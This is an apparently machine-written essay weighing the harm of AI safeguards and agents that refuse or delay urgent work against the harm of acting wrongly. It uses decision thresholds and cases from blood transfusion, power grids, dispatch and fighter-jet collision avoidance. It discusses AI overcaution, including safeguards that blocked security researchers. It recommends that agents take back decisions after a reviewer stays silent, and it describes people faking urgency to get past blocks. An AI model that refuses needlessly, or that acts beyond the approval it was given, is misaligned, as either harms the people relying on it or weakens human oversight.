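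Computer security researchers complained about Fable 5 as soon as it came out. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model ended a conversation when asked to read a blog post, according to 凤凰网科技's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that a request to write secure code could trigger the fallback, as though the classifier were reacting to keywords. But he thought it sensible to start with strict limits and loosen them later.

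A delay could matter a great deal to someone repairing a system during an attack, but none of these complaints describes an attack that succeeded because of a fallback. Anthropic also gave a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards removed. This does not help organisations outside that group, such as a small hospital that comes under attack without having applied for access.

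### Injuries

Neither these studies nor Anthropic's documents describe anyone injured because a safeguard blocked a language-model agent. This is weak evidence that blocking agents is harmless, since the studies used fictional patients and simulated robots and could hardly have found an injury.

Safeguards that block urgent work may have caused few injuries so far, because a doctor can usually act without the agent, and a member of the public can phone for an ambulance or ask a different chatbot. These alternatives will protect patients less if hospitals let agents do more of the work alone and keep fewer staff who can take over.

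Injuries would also be hard to trace to a safeguard, as they are when infusion pumps block a dose. An AI company can see that its classifier blocked a request, but it usually won't know what happened to the patient. The hospital would need its own record of when a safeguard stopped the agent and when someone finished the task.

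## How should the harm of refusing be weighed against the harm of waiting?

Nobody has good figures for how much harm safeguards cause by blocking urgent work, but designers still have to decide when a system should act, refuse or ask a person. They can estimate the expected harm of each choice by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, then pick the choice with the lowest total. These estimates are often rough, but in some emergencies, such as severe bleeding, one choice is so much better than the others that rough estimates are enough.

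### Acting or refusing

Let p be the probability that an action is right, D the harm of refusing it if it is right (a false stop), and W the harm of allowing it if it is wrong (a missed stop). Refusing does harm only if the action was right, so its expected harm is pD. Allowing does harm only if the action was wrong, so its expected harm is (1 − p)W. Allowing is therefore better when

p > W / (W + D)

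If a wrong action and a wrongful refusal are equally harmful, the system should act whenever the action is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the system should act only when the action is more than 90% likely to be right.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent proposes to start a drug, and 90% of similar proposals have turned out to be right. Refusing a right proposal does 10 units of harm, and allowing a wrong one does 30. Allowing this proposal has an expected harm of 0.1 × 30 = 3, and refusing it has an expected harm of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent should go ahead, even though a wrong action is three times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. With these harms, allowing a proposal does less expected harm than refusing it whenever the chance that it is right is above 30/40, or 75%.

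A system that refuses whenever it has any doubt behaves as if the threshold were close to 100%. That makes sense if D is tiny, as when someone locked out of a file can get access the next morning.

### Asking a person

Besides treating or withholding treatment, doctors can often order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two, and its risks and errors narrow that range.

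For an automated system, asking a person serves as the test. The harm of asking is the harm from the delay plus the harm from the reviewer's mistakes. In the hospital example, suppose each minute of delay does 0.5 units of harm if the drug is needed. The drug is needed 90% of the time, so each minute of waiting has an expected harm of 0.45. Acting at once has an expected harm of 3, so even with a reviewer who makes no mistakes, asking is better only if the answer comes within about 6.7 minutes.

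If the reviewer misses one wrong request in five, this adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.6 units, and the limit falls to about 5.3 minutes. If the reviewer also turns down 5% of the right requests, the limit falls to about 4.6 minutes.

For a reviewer who misses a share m of wrong requests but never refuses a right one, and a delay that does h units of harm per minute, the limit in minutes is

(1 − p)(1 − m)W / (ph)

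This limit drops quickly as the agent improves. If 99% of its proposals are right, it should wait only about 29 seconds for the same reviewer. A confirmation request that made sense for an early version of a system may therefore do more harm than good in a later one.

The two thresholds also move closer together as the wait gets longer. With a five-minute wait and a reviewer who misses one wrong request in five, the agent should refuse if p is below 44%, ask if it is between 44% and 91%, and act if it is above 91%. With a 15-minute wait, it should ask only between 71% and 76%, and with a wait of more than 16 minutes, it should never ask.

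Asking also has no value if the answer can't change the decision. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of a patient whose chance of heart disease is 98% if an exercise test is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. Many doctors would skip the test because they would treat the patient either way. Asking an engineer who approves every request likewise adds delay without preventing any errors.

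How well people review a request depends partly on how long they get. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews research on self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver. Drivers generally perform poorly if they get much less time than they need. They also seem to do slightly worse with far too much time, partly because they take longer to respond. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) found that a uniform limit of seven seconds was often too short, especially in complex traffic.

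A hurried review can do less expected harm than a careful one, even if it misses more errors. Suppose that in the hospital example, a reviewer with one minute misses half of the wrong requests, and one with four minutes misses a fifth. The expected harm is 1.95 for the hurried review and 2.4 for the careful one. If a wrong drug did 100 units of harm instead of 30, the careful review would be better, with an expected harm of 3.8 compared with 5.45.

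### Taking the decision back

A system that asks a person must also decide how long to wait for an answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied this with software assistants that they and their colleagues used at the University of Southern California. The assistants, all called Friday, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers for research talks.

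In an early version, Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide for itself and when to ask. If it asked and the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely, while the other people at a meeting didn't know whether the user would come. The researchers then had Friday make the decision itself if the user didn't reply within five minutes. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

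The fixed limit failed because it was set without considering what Friday would do when the time ran out. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with plans in which the human and the agent could pass a decision back and forth. They wrote "H(5)A" for a plan in which the human has five minutes to answer and the agent then decides. Other plans postponed the meeting to gain time.

To compare plans, they took the expected quality of the decision at each moment a reply might come, subtracted the harm of waiting until then, and weighted the result by the probability of a reply at that moment. If the plan returned the decision to the agent after five minutes, they added the quality of the agent's own decision minus the harm of a five-minute delay, weighted by the probability that nobody had replied.

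The hospital example shows why taking a decision back from a reviewer who hasn't answered can help. Suppose the reviewer answers after two minutes 80% of the time and otherwise never answers. Acting at once has an expected harm of 3. Asking and waiting indefinitely has the same expected harm, because the patient goes without the drug whenever the reviewer doesn't answer. Asking, waiting two minutes, and then acting if there is no answer lowers the expected harm to about 2.

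This works because silence after two minutes means no answer is coming. If a reply were equally likely in every minute, and each minute of waiting did the same harm, the reviewer's silence would give the agent no new reason to stop waiting. Taking the decision back would then make sense only if delay became more harmful over time, as it often does in an emergency.

Acting after a long silence can also be a mistake, because a late action does less good. After t minutes the agent can prevent only D − ht units of harm, so the threshold for acting rises to W / (W + D − ht). In the hospital example, the threshold reaches 90% after about 13 minutes. From then on, the agent should drop the proposal.

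Friday used the new method around the clock for several months and made thousands of decisions. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible, but the worst mistakes involved missed meetings, so this is weak evidence that the method would work in hospitals. Users also wanted to forbid some actions outright, and the researchers added fixed rules that the calculation could not override.

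*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that these plans could govern when an agent built on a language model acts, asks or returns control. The calculations would have to allow for uncertainty about what a tool will do, whether the agent can undo the effects and whether a person is available.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. An agent can continue other parts of its job while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. On average, losses under the paper's method were 18% to 31% lower than under three standard rules for when to ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it loses less by waiting. In the hospital example, asking four minutes before the drug is due extends the limit from 5.3 minutes to 9.3, because those four minutes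 of waiting do no harm.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studied an agent that can hand its work over to a stronger model instead of a person. When the agent has finished and must either submit its answer or hand over, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L. Here q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the loss from handing over, and L is the loss from a wrong answer. If the stronger model is right 95% of the time and the loss from handing over is a twentieth of the loss from a wrong answer, the agent should hand over when its own chance of being right is below 90%.

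### Uncrossmatched blood

Someone who is bleeding to death needs blood quickly, but incompatible blood can also kill. Before a planned transfusion, a laboratory identifies the patient's blood group, looks for antibodies that could attack donated red cells, and checks that the chosen units are compatible. The compatibility check may include a crossmatch, in which samples of the patient's and donor's blood are mixed. *Blood transfusion and the anaesthetist* puts the standard process at about 45 minutes.

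In an emergency, a hospital can immediately release group O red cells, which suit most patients whatever their blood group. The main remaining danger is that the patient has other antibodies, which people can develop after a transfusion or a pregnancy. If these antibodies destroy the donated cells, the resulting haemolytic reaction can damage the kidneys or be fatal.

Haemolytic reactions to uncross-matched blood are rare. Fiorellino and Warkentin (2018), in *Acute haemolysis, DIC and renal failure after transfusion of uncross-matched blood*, reviewed 14 studies and found two acute reactions in 3,998 cases, or about one in 2,000. Radkay, Triulzi and Yazer (2012) counted any haemolysis that laboratory tests could detect and found it in one of 218 patients.

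Delay looks much more dangerous. Hosseinpour, Magnotti and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Whole Blood Transfusion in Hemorrhaging Civilian Trauma Patients*, studied 1,952 patients who received whole blood within two hours of reaching hospital. After adjustment for other differences, patients who received it in the second half-hour had about twice the odds of dying within a day as those who received it in the first. About 14% of the patients died within a day, and doubling the odds from that level adds roughly ten percentage points to the risk of death.

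A 45-minute wait for tests might therefore cause about ten extra deaths per 100 patients. If a death counts as 1, the harm of waiting, D, is 0.1. If we assume, far too pessimistically, that every reaction is fatal, the harm of a reaction, W, is 1. The threshold is then 1/1.1, or about 91%, so doctors should give the blood immediately unless the chance of a reaction exceeds about 9%. The higher published estimate of that chance is 0.5%.

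*Every Minute Counts* (Meyer, Vincent et al., 2017) gives an uncertain estimate of the harm from delay. In 680 patients at 12 North American trauma centres, each extra minute between the call for blood and its arrival was associated with 5% higher odds of death. About 15% of the patients died within a day, so this is roughly 0.6 percentage points a minute. However, the study did not assign patients to different waiting times, and a slow delivery may also have been a sign of other problems with a patient's care.

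When doctors treat the sickest patients first, those who wait can even have a lower death rate than those treated quickly. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of mortality available at emergency department arrival*, studied 124 badly bleeding patients at a South Korean hospital. Of those who got blood within 15 minutes, 54.5% died, compared with 23.7% of those who waited more than an hour. Faster transfusion almost certainly didn't cause the higher death rate. The patients treated first were sicker, which makes delay look safer than it is.

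The decision would be the same even if these figures contained a large error. If 45 minutes of delay caused one extra death per 100 patients instead of ten, and every reaction were fatal, doctors should still give the blood unless the chance of a reaction exceeded about 1%. That threshold is about twice the higher published estimate.

Experience at a Berlin hospital also showed that doctors can start a transfusion before finishing the tests. *Safety of Uncrossmatched ABO-Compatible RBCs in Alloimmunized Patients with Bleeding* (Ringel, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,109 emergency patients treated there over 15 years. Tests found antibodies in 413, and staff avoided incompatible blood for 394 of these patients by switching to other units. The other 19 received some incompatible blood, but none had a clinically significant reaction. The study relied on doctors to report reactions,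 and heavy bleeding can hide mild ones, but a pattern of severe reactions would have been hard to miss.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires procedures to speed up transfusion in life-threatening emergencies. The requesting doctor must sign for the blood, but can do so after its release, so the paperwork need not delay the transfusion.

For a patient who can safely wait an hour, however, D is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%, so even a small risk of a reaction justifies the test. Between these cases, doctors have to judge the individual patient. *Blood Transfusion Management for Patients Treated With Anti-CD38 Monoclonal Antibodies* notes that reactions are probably more common in people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who have had transfusions before.

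### A grid action needed within seconds

On an electricity grid, an action may stop being useful long before a person could review it. Suppose that during the Iberian collapse, which took about half a minute, an agent had proposed connecting more of Spain's shunt reactors to lower the voltage.

If each second of waiting did as much harm as a minute does in the hospital example, and the other numbers stayed the same, the limit for asking would fall from 5.3 minutes to 5.3 seconds. An operator could barely read the request in that time. Asking another AI model would be quicker but could still take much of that time. In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a study of computing tasks for driverless vehicles, calls to a language model took 3.0 seconds on average, and one in twenty took more than 4.3 seconds.

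Current agents can also be too slow to act in time. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tested agents on robot tasks with short time limits. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol completed none of them in real time. It scored 46.1% when the researchers counted only a hundredth of its computing time, so slowness explains much of the failure. Human operators scored 85.4% in real time.

People therefore have to decide in advance whether to act or refuse. Engineers can spend months estimating p, D and W, simulating disturbances and arguing about the results, because delay does no harm before the emergency starts. During a disturbance, a simple device applies the rule they chose. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* describes a similar division of labour, in which the language model occasionally adjusts the rules and a faster program applies them. If the model is late, the program continues with the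 last rules it received.

Britain's automatic load shedding is an advance decision of this kind. If a national blackout would be 50 times as harmful as disconnecting one block of customers unnecessarily, relays should disconnect the block once the chance that this is needed to prevent a blackout exceeds about 2%. The figure of 50 is only illustrative, but engineers accept relays that sometimes disconnect customers unnecessarily because a blackout would be so much worse. Relays still shouldn't disconnect customers at every small dip in frequency, because the chance of a blackout is then far below 2%.

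A rule made in advance can become outdated, as the trip setting on Britain's small generators did. W grew with the number of generators, but the setting stayed the same. Someone therefore needs to recalculate the rule when the grid changes, not only after the rule fails.

### An emergency call

Suppose a caller reports that a man has collapsed and is breathing strangely. A dispatch agent estimates a 10% chance of a treatable cardiac arrest. It can send an ambulance now, or ask questions for two more minutes and send one only if the answers confirm the arrest.

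Stieglis and colleagues found a 6% relative drop in survival per minute, so a two-minute delay lowers a 50% chance of survival to about 44%. The expected loss from asking is therefore about 0.1 × 0.06, or 0.006 lives.

Sending an ambulance unnecessarily can also lead to deaths, because it may be busy when someone else needs it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that another cardiac arrest occurs nearby while the ambulance is away, and that the second patient then waits five extra minutes. That patient's chance of survival falls by about 13 percentage points, so W is about 0.0013 lives. The dispatcher should send the ambulance immediately if the chance that the first call is a cardiac arrest is above about 2%, and here it is 10%.

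On a night when only one ambulance is free, the chance that another patient needs it might be 30% instead of 1%. The threshold then rises to about 40%, and the dispatcher should ask the questions first. The figures for the second patient are invented, and a real service would have to estimate them from its own records, but the example shows why using the same threshold every night would be a mistake. A dispatcher who can recall the ambulance also has less reason to wait, because recalling it avoids most of the harm of a needless dispatch.

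### When nobody knows the probabilities

Nobody has exact numbers for these calculations, but a designer only needs enough information to tell which side of the threshold a case falls on. For emergency blood, the decision would be the same even if the estimate of harm from delay were ten times too high. If a small change in the numbers would reverse the decision, the two choices are about equally good on average, so choosing the wrong one adds little harm.

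A bigger danger is a confident estimate that is badly wrong. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it referred decisions to a human. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was 75% to 80%. An agent's confidence in its own proposal is therefore a poor value for p. The share of similar past proposals that turned out to be right would be much better.

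The models also had very different thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini tended to act if it had at least a 53% chance of being right, while Llama 3.3 70B usually referred decisions to a human however accurate it was. After training on worked calculations, one small model made almost no mistakes when the researchers told it the probability, but its score fell to about 84% when they didn't. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but a model still needs an estimate of the probability to use it.

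Starting cautiously helps with a new system. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, point out that a system may never discover its mistakes if it learns whether an answer was right only when it asks an expert. Their method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the system's accuracy until experts have checked enough answers. In a run of 50,000 questions, their formula treats nine right answers out of ten as an accuracy of about 16%, and 900 out of 1,000 as 84%.

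That caution has a downside in an emergency, because patients have to wait while the system builds its record. Their method accounts for the length of the experts' queue, but they tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions. A hospital could safely collect much of the record by having the agent make proposals while doctors make every decision, then comparing the two.

### Rare catastrophes and irreversible actions

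An average can hide a small chance of disaster. In the hospital example, suppose 1% of wrong actions do 10,000 units of harm and the rest do 30. W rises from 30 to about 130 and the threshold from 75% to 93%, so an agent that is right 90% of the time should no longer act alone. The hospital could easily overlook this danger, because even after 300 wrong actions without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still plausibly be as high as 1% of wrong actions.

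This is a good argument for a hard limit on actions that could do enormous damage, but the same test has to apply to refusals. *Fatal cold agglutinin-induced haemolytic anaemia* describes a patient who died within hours of an emergency transfusion of group O blood because of an unusual antibody, and concludes that doctors should weigh the risks of such a transfusion against the risks of delay. A rule against uncrossmatched blood would have prevented the transfusion that killed this patient, but on the figures above, many more people would die waiting.

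Irreversible actions raise a similar problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always ask a human before doing something they can't undo, such as deleting files or sending an email. This is good advice for most office work, because waiting keeps both options open and gives time for more information to arrive.

In an emergency, waiting can be as irreversible as acting. Doctors can't undo a transfusion, but a patient who needs one may bleed to death while they wait. Before making a system wait for an answer, a designer should ask whether the action will still help when the answer comes. If it won't, waiting amounts to a refusal, and the designer should compare the permanent harm of acting with the permanent harm of not acting.

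### False claims of urgency

People can exploit a system that becomes less strict in emergencies. Someone who wants a password or a dangerous drug may falsely claim that a patient will die without it. If the system believes the claim, that person has in effect chosen the value of D.

The value of p may also change once people learn the rule. Suppose 5% of those who report an emergency are lying. If claiming urgency is enough to get past the block, more people will lie, and the share might rise to 30%. The chance that a request is right would then drop from 95% to 70%, below the 75% threshold in the hospital example, and a rule that looked safe on the old data would no longer be safe.

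A system can guard against lies by giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Falling blood pressure on a hospital monitor is better evidence than a typed message, as was the uniformed officer on video in Dallas. Reviewing requests afterward, as with the doctor's signature for emergency blood, also discourages lying without adding delay.

The threat also depends on what a liar could gain. Few people would invent a haemorrhage to get a bag of group O blood, just as few steal public defibrillators. But one successful lie to get the administrator password for a hospital's network could shut down the hospital. A claim of urgency can therefore be enough to release the blood immediately, but not to hand over the password without checking the request first.

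### One error repeated across many copies

An AI agent with a badly chosen threshold for acting may make the same mistake in a thousand hospitals, whereas a doctor with poor judgement affects one ward. Changing the model can also move the threshold everywhere at once. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-nano needed about a 91% chance of being right before it tended to act, compared with 53% for GPT-5-mini. A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without testing could immediately get far more unapproved actions.

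Shared errors change the expected harm when simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones, as when thousands of solar inverters disconnect at once. If the harm per failure stays at 30 units, 1,000 agents that each have a 10% chance of failing do 3,000 units of expected harm, whether they fail separately or all together. If each failure did ten times as much harm when the agents failed together, W would rise from 30 to 300 and the threshold from 75% to about 97%.

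But false stops can multiply in the same way, as they did with the stranded trains in Britain and the Waymo cars in San Francisco, so D rises too. If both harms rise tenfold, the threshold goes back to 75%, so having many identical agents is not by itself a reason to refuse more often. A designer has to estimate what would happen if every copy acted wrongly at once and if every copy refused at once.

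## What can a system do instead of simply refusing?

A system that is unsure about an urgent action can often do something more useful than refuse. It can carry out a reversible part of the action, keep only the vital function running, or act on prior approval. It can also wait for a limited time and then follow a stated default, let a person override the block, hand over the controls, or restart once the problem has gone.

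Each alternative to refusing works only in some emergencies. The most encouraging evidence comes from fighter aircraft, where a system that takes control at the last moment has saved at least 13 pilots. Hospitals provide the most discouraging evidence, because emergency access to patients' records has tended to become routine there.

### Starting while a check runs

Doctors treating a badly bleeding patient can start with group O blood and switch to better-matched units when the laboratory finishes testing. An ambulance service can likewise send a crew while the call-taker is still asking questions.

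Consider again the hospital agent whose proposals are right 90% of the time, where a wrong drug does 30 units of harm and each minute without a needed drug does 0.5. Suppose a reviewer who makes no mistakes needs ten minutes. The expected harm is 3 if the agent acts at once and 4.5 if it waits. Suppose the agent can also give a small first dose that prevents 80% of the harm from the delay and does only 3 units of harm if the drug is wrong. Giving that dose while the reviewer works lowers the expected harm to 1.2.

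Taking a partial action while waiting for approval fails if nobody can fully undo that first step. A drug stays in the blood for a while after the drip stops, and a recalled ambulance may be far from the next patient. A half-finished action can also be worse than none, as when an agent shuts down a faulty payment system and then can't start the old one. Designers should check what state each partial action would leave behind if the approval never came.

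### Keeping the vital function going

A system can switch to a reduced mode that drops nonessential functions and keeps the rest. The Tandem insulin pumps that stopped because of a suspected alarm fault could have used such a mode.

A reduced mode only works if the vital function doesn't depend on the part that has failed. For example, a pump that can't control how much it delivers may give a fatal dose if it keeps running.

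A reduced mode should also keep as much protection as possible, unlike the basic mode on infusion pumps, which drops every dose limit.

People may also not notice that a machine is no longer working fully, as happened with Baxter's pumps. A reduced mode therefore needs an obvious alarm and a deadline for repairs, or staff may come to treat it as normal.

### Approval in advance

A system can carry out a specific response that people approved in advance for a particular emergency. Vanderbilt's separate insulin entry for poisoned patients works this way, as do the relays that disconnect customers when a grid's frequency falls too far.

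The emergency needs a precise definition. "Critically ill" would be too broad, because it covers nearly everyone in intensive care and would in effect remove the limit. Two consecutive blood pressure readings below a set level would be much harder to interpret too broadly. The approval should also have a cap, such as a maximum dose, and a date on which someone has to review it.

Records of past overrides can help people foresee which emergencies need an approval, because they show which needs the normal rules left out.

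### Waiting until the last moment

Some systems give a person a limited time to respond and then follow a stated default, as trains with emergency brake override do.

Fighter aircraft have a particularly successful system of this kind. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that controlled flight into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, explains on its *Auto GCAS* page that pilots can pass out from hard turns, become disoriented, or concentrate too hard on a target.

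The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent crash, it prompts the pilot to act, according to the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, steers the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control. The pilot can override it, Defence Blog reports.

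The system acts so late because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. If it pulled up early, it would interrupt manoeuvres they intended, and they would want to switch it off. Waiting also provides better evidence that the pilot needs help, because one who still hasn't pulled up at the last moment has probably passed out or lost track of the ground. The wait does no harm as long as the aircraft has enough height left to recover.

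Few other emergencies let a system wait until the last moment without doing harm and then take an action that is nearly always right, as pulling up is when an aircraft nears the ground. A bleeding patient gets worse every minute of the wait, and low blood pressure has many causes that need different treatments.

US Air Force researchers evaluated Auto GCAS on 103 flights before the service adopted it, and the system pulled up 1,670 times without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the fighter fleet. That record is still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 560, but an unconscious pilot's chances are far worse without the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this type in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing it.

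Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions.

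These figures come from the system's developers and users, but they are more convincing than most counts of lives saved because a flight recording can show an aircraft heading for the ground with no response from the pilot. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a video of the system recovering one such aircraft.

### Emergency access to patient records

Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that in a crisis, a doctor's access to information matters more than privacy. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* reports that emergency access usually requires the doctor to give a reason, in addition to the log and the later review. Wales went further by giving clinicians unrestricted but audited access to shared records, according to *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*.

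The arrangement depends on somebody doing the review. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a Norwegian hospital's access logs and found that staff bypassed the normal restrictions too often for these uses to be considered exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or uninformative.

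Other Norwegian figures are similar. A study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. Hystad's master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), reports that exceptions made up 17% of record look-ups in Røstad's later study of eight hospitals.

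Hystad also obtained figures from a hospital trust in southern Norway. In August and September 2013, its staff used an exception 33,577 times, and only 180 of these uses were for emergencies. The most common reason, with 10,031 uses, was internal quality control. Another 6,733 were for enquiries from a clinician treating the patient.

That is about 550 exceptions a day, only three of them emergencies. Someone could easily review three cases a day, and Direktoratet for e-helse's *Fact sheet 14*, guidance for Norwegian health services, requires hospitals to follow up each emergency use as a deviation from the rules. Most of the rest appear to have been ordinary work that the access rules did not cover, and hospitals should change the rules to permit it. Røstad and Edsberg found that the more informative reasons in the log were a good starting point for this, and the staff panel Hystad surveyed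 ranked the lack of suitable automatic access as its biggest problem.

Having few cases doesn't guarantee that anyone will review them, though. Australian patients can restrict access to their national health record, and clinicians can override the restriction in an emergency. In 2019 the Australian National Audit Office found that monthly uses of the override had risen from 80 to 205 in eight months. Only 8.2% of uses involved a record that the patient had restricted. Even a snooper wouldn't have needed the override for the other records, so clinicians most likely misunderstood it.

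The agency that runs the Australian system asked for an explanation of every use. Some organisations never replied, and the agency hadn't reported any of the doubtful cases to the privacy regulator, the OAIC.

By 2022, clinicians were using the override about 550 times a month. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, published in 2024, surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had all used it that year. When asked whether they had used it, 65% of those that answered said they hadn't. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. More than 63% gave no reason that matched the legal definition of an emergency, but this probably includes 98 respondents who didn't know why, or even whether, their organisation had used the override.

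Software can reduce the work of reviewing record accesses. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System logged more than 4 million accesses in a single week. It proposes finding legitimate explanations automatically, so that people need to examine only the unexplained accesses. In a Norwegian trial that Hystad describes, a program scored 7.3 million look-ups for unusual patterns and gave 150 of them an especially high score. Managers followed up 29, which is a manageable number, but these figures don't show how many improper look-ups had ordinary patterns.

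Logging can also deter staff from opening records they need. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system would record it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had stopped them from reading such information. Avoiding a needed record for this reason has the same effect as a false stop, even though the system would have allowed access.

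Still, staff without a convenient override tend to find workarounds. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes staff at Swedish hospitals who wrote a password on a consultation room's wall and left a shared system logged in. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's auditor general, found that staff at two of four hospital trusts had borrowed each other's logins. The log then records the wrong person, so a later review can't tell who used the system.

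Another way to limit misuse is to open less of the record. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes an override in which the system infers what the emergency is and releases only the relevant records. This would protect privacy, but a wrong inference could hide vital information. For example, if a patient's heart problem comes from an overdose of a psychiatric drug, the doctor may need the psychiatric notes. The design would need a quick way to open the rest of the record.

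### Heart implants that strangers must be able to reach

Reviewing access afterwards is little use if an anonymous attacker could kill someone in the meantime. For example, doctors adjust many pacemakers and implanted defibrillators by radio, and an attacker who could send the same commands might switch the device off. The device should therefore reject commands from strangers, but a patient who collapses far from home will get treatment from doctors the device doesn't recognize, and they may need to change its settings. *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) describes this as a tension between security and privacy on one side and safety and usefulness on the other.

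A password engraved on a bracelet would let any emergency team access a patient's implant, unless the patient had left the bracelet at home. A password tattooed on the skin can't get lost, but it is permanent and other people may see it. Another option is a wristband that makes the implant block access by strangers while the patient wears it. An emergency team could take the wristband off, and if the patient lost it, the implant would be unprotected but still accessible.

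*Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) describes interviews in which 13 people with heart implants judged mock-ups of eight security systems. The patients did not want some of the systems that would have worked technically. They cared about safety and security, but also about their self-image and unwelcome cultural or historical associations.

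Thirteen people are too few to show which system most patients would prefer. But their objections still matter, because a bracelet that the patient refuses to wear won't help an emergency team. Patients also have less choice than users of other devices. Denning and colleagues point out that patients can't turn the implant off or walk away from it, and that it stays in use even when they are unconscious.

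### Manual control and automatic reset

Someone at the scene may immediately see what a system can't detect. In Dallas, a deputy constable offered to drive a Waymo car out of the way, and in Seoul, passengers opened the doors of a burning train by hand.

Manual control fails if people can't find it or need special equipment to use it. At Daegu, passengers had to find door levers under the seats in thick smoke, and most of the stranded British trains needed a technician with a laptop. People can also misuse manual control, as when a pilot deployed the spoilers above the runway at Toronto. Manual control therefore suits actions that a person on the spot can judge well, with controls that are easy to reach and work without power or a network connection.

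An AI agent may also undo what a person has just done. If a nurse turns down a drip while the agent is still pursuing its old target, the agent may turn it back up. Once someone takes manual control, the agent should stop acting until a person hands control back.

Automatic reset is suitable when a problem comes from outside the system and measurements show it has ended, as with the frequency dip that stopped the British trains. It is unsuitable for an unexplained internal fault, because each restart could repeat the damage. Even when the cause is external, the system should stop retrying after a few attempts, because the problem may persist, as it did on the damaged power line in Virginia.

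Identical machines should also restart at slightly different times. If data centres using 3,000 MW all returned to the grid in the same second, they could cause a sudden shortage of power.

### A drip, a power grid and an ambulance service

Most AI agents that do urgent work would need to combine several of these alternatives. The times suggested here are illustrative, and each operator would have to work out its own.

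An agent might adjust a noradrenaline drip to keep a patient's blood pressure up. If a check blocks a change or the pressure sensor fails, the agent should sound an alarm and leave the drip at the last rate a nurse confirmed, because the drug wears off quickly and stopping it could make the patient's blood pressure drop. If an opioid is suppressing a patient's breathing, stopping the drug would be the better fallback.

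If the patient's blood pressure is falling, the agent should ask the nurse to approve a higher dose. If nobody answers within a minute, it should call the emergency team and, if two separate measurements agree, make one small increase that the doctor approved in advance. It should make only one, because a faulty reading could otherwise cause repeated increases. The log should record the readings, the dose, the time of the request and who answered. It should also record the blood pressure for the next ten minutes, so that people can tell whether blocking an increase harmed the patient.

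An agent that switches grid equipment can wait several minutes for an operator to approve planned work. But in a collapse as fast as Spain's, it should take only actions that engineers have approved in advance, such as connecting a shunt reactor when the voltage is too high. If the automatic check crashes or takes longer than a second, the command should expire, because the grid may have changed since the agent chose it. The system should then leave the equipment as it is and rely on ordinary protective relays, which must work without the agent.

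A line that a crew is repairing needs a stricter rule. It should stay locked out until the crew releases it, however urgent the agent's reason for using it.

The grid agent's log needs timestamps from accurate, synchronised clocks, because investigators may have to work out the order of events within the same second. The log should also include the commands the check blocked and the settings at the time, so engineers can look for the same mistake in other equipment.

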